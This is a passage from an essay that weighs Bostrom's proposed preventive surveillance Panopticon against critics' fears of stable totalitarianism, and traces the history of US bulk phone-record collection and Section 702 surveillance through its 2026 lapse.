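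Bostrom argues that governments would have to build the Panopticon before the danger appeared and leave it mostly unused. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might then have only hours or days, while building the Panopticon would take many years. When they build it, nobody will know what the weapon will be, so nobody can design the system to look only for that weapon. It has to be able to recognise almost any activity.

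He also suggests narrower measures and would probably start with them. In biology, governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else would need a machine for it.

| Question | Controls on biology | High-tech Panopticon |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Access to certain materials and machines without permission | Whatever the authorities put on the list, then or later |
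| Whom do the enforcers watch? | Laboratory staff, suppliers and their customers | Everyone |
| By what means? | Background checks and tracking of equipment | Cameras and microphones worn all day, AI and police |
| For how long? | While the materials and machines are dangerous | Indefinitely, since the next invention could always be worse |
| Who decides? | The industry's regulators | Whoever runs the monitoring stations |

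Bostrom points out that the controls on biology protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. The Panopticon would protect against many more, but only because it would have no fixed target. This makes its scope creep hard to define. People can identify scope creep in a chip ban by comparing its present target with its original one, but a system built to detect anything starts with every target it could acquire.

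Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. The cameras don't enforce that limit, because a system that can recognise somebody assembling a bomb can also recognise somebody reading a forbidden book, and officials can change which acts it flags.

Bostrom writes that he says almost nothing about the disadvantages because people already know them, but he does list several. A despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who felt they were always on the record might become bland and cautious. If a bad ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", since there would be no other country to show a better way. He calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building one creates a risk that somebody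 will turn the key. As a safeguard, he suggests that several independent parties should have to agree before the system can operate, which is also the principle behind Buterin's three signatures. He leaves open how well that would work, and whether the world should build such a system at all.

In one passage, Bostrom comes close to endorsing a pivotal act. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a stabilising scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

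### What the critics fear

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) had made the main objection a decade earlier in *The totalitarian threat*, published in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage reprinted on Econlib (2008), Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more at 5%, which he says is a guess. He also thinks people who want a world government to protect them from global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for something worse.

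His reason concerns succession. Totalitarian states have tended to weaken when their founders die, because their successors have seen the outside world and lost faith in the system. A regime could isolate its future leaders, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan argued in a post on Econlib (2005) that this dilemma lasts only as long as there are rivals. A world government would have none, so it could keep its next leaders ignorant without falling behind. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a regime of this kind that could last indefinitely.

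Caplan's argument applies more to the Panopticon's institutions than to its cameras. A hundred countries that each watched their own citizens would still be rivals, and a citizen of one might escape to another. But Bostrom argues that a plotter could release a pandemic from a single unmonitored country, and that other states would have grounds to treat such a country as a danger. His proposal therefore needs both universal surveillance and something like a world government to guard against the cheapest weapons, and Caplan fears that combination most.

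The law professor Ilya Somin, who recommends Caplan's chapter in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, is less pessimistic. He guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below 50%, but says the results would be so bad that a small risk should give people pause. Bostrom reasons the same way about black balls, and neither side has a probability it can defend. The more likely someone thinks easy weapons are, the more willing they will be to accept a 5% risk of permanent tyranny.

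In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too much on governance. If there is no such trend, there is much less reason to build the surveillance system in advance, but this doesn't refute Bostrom, whose argument requires only one black ball.

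*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacked the Panopticon as if Bostrom had recommended it. A commenter objected that Bostrom would agree about the dangers of totalitarianism, and the essay's author conceded some sloppy wording. Bostrom had argued "pro tanto", offering one reason in favour without claiming that it outweighed the reasons against. The concession is fair, but Bostrom set aside most of the reasons against, and those decide whether a preventive system stays narrow.

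### Everybody's telephone records

The United States built a preventive surveillance programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Within a month, President George W. Bush had secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not its content. The agency's reasoning resembled Bostrom's. It didn't know who the next plotters were, so it wanted everybody's records before it needed them.

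The legal basis came later. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask a court for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side, accepted that the telephone companies' complete records were relevant because they included the records of unknown terrorists. The ruling extended a law about evidence for particular investigations to the records of people whom nobody suspected.

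The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst with a reasonable suspicion about a number could look up every number it had been in contact with, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 contacts, the last step of one search reaches 75³, or more than 420,000, numbers.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and recommended ending the programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the government had interpreted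 the word "relevant" far more broadly than Congress had approved, but did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

Section 215 was due to expire a few weeks later, so Congress had to vote on it. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection, which stopped that November. The phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each target and could collect records only within two links of contact from that target. The law was narrower, but in 2017 the agency still received over 500 million call records, including duplicates, from orders for about 40 targets. The NSA deleted its collection in 2018, after finding records in it that the agency had no authority to receive, and gave up the programme the following year. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

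The programme is a case of function creep in Koops's strict sense, since officials changed the meaning of a law without telling the public. It also shows that a preventive system covering a whole country can end. But ending the bulk collection took fourteen years and required a leak, an independent board, a court that heard both sides and a law with an expiry date. The board had also found the programme nearly useless, and a programme that had stopped several attacks would have been much harder to end.

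The US government can still collect some business records under an older, narrower form of its authority. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, counts the distinct identifiers, such as telephone numbers, in the records they collect this way. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives 268,369 for 2025, up from 63,260 in 2024.

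### Section 702

The larger programme today rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added it in 2008 to legalise another wiretapping programme from after the attacks, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains. Each year the surveillance court approves the kinds of information the agencies may seek and the procedures they must follow. Analysts then choose the targets without individual warrants. A target must be a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. American companies must hand over the target's communications.

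If a target writes to an American, the agencies store that message too. Officials can later search the database for an American's name, email address or telephone number. The search collects nothing new, but it lets officials use surveillance of foreigners to learn about Americans. Until 2024 the FBI could even search these messages, which were collected as foreign intelligence, only to find evidence of ordinary crimes.

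| Year | Foreign targets | FBI searches for Americans | Search terms for Americans at three other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The other agencies are the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. The FBI counts its years from December to November. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, so the total fell by 94% in three years.

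Congress deserves only part of the credit, because more than half of the fall between 2022 and 2024 came before the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act tightened the rules in April 2024. ODNI says that much of the law put into statute what the FBI had already begun to do. Section 702 was up for renewal at the time, which gave the FBI a reason to improve its conduct. The law requires staff to write down a justification and get approval before each search for an American, and the Justice Department audits every one. Searches only for evidence of a crime are now illegal, except in emergencies or to meet the duty to find material for court cases. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* also quotes officials who credit "individual caution", but caution can fade, and the total rose by about a third in 2025.

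The searches at the other three agencies roughly doubled while the FBI's fell. The number of foreign targets rose by 30% in two years, and ODNI reports that it has risen every year except 2020 since the published counts began. The 2024 law also widened the programme by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and extending the duty to cooperate to almost any company with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The exceptions include hotels, homes and restaurants. Congress did this openly, so it isn't function creep in the strict sense, but neither drug traffickers nor server maintenance was part of the original case for the programme. Supporters of a renewal need votes, so both sides can ask for something in return.

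The surveillance court has sometimes restrained the growth. In February 2025 it refused the government's request to collect information on drug traffickers because the rules for handling Americans' data were not strict enough. The government amended the rules and got approval in April.

The official counts can be too high or too low. The FBI counts search terms, and one person may have ten of them. If it runs fifty searches together and one concerns an American, it counts all fifty. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, says that the FBI, CIA and NSA used filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging the filtering as a search. Those uses wouldn't appear in any count or audit. According to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It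 Spies on Americans*, the surveillance court objected to the filters in March 2026 but approved another year of collection. The ruling was still secret in the autumn, past the government's own deadline for releasing it. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says that its searches are more than 99% compliant, which may be true of the searches it logged.

### A law that has lapsed and a programme that continues

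Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted 235 to 191 in April 2026 to extend the law to 2029, but on 5 June the Senate refused, by 47 to 52, to take up the bill. The law lapsed later that month.

Collection hardly changed after the lapse, because the statute lets the agencies continue until the court's yearly approval runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*), which will happen on 17 March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial drop in the communications collected, though he feared that companies might stop cooperating. Some lawmakers wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which congressional leaders also chose for the new chip controls.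 Democrats will control the next Congress, and members of both parties expect it to demand stronger limits on surveillance.

Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen organisations signed a letter opposing the defence-bill route. They say officials have misused Section 702 to search for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also argue that AI makes bulk analysis of Americans' data cheaper, which would reduce the labour that once limited such searches.

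A strict new Section 702 wouldn't cover all of this, because the government may legally buy personal information, including location data, from commercial brokers without a warrant. Mother Jones reports that such purchases have expanded with little oversight. According to the same article, there are 120,000 roadside cameras made by the company Flock. Bostrom thought the Panopticon might arrive gradually, without any catastrophe, as monitoring became cheaper and more convenient. In November 2026, voters in several American cities chose to remove Flock cameras or to forbid new ones without public approval.
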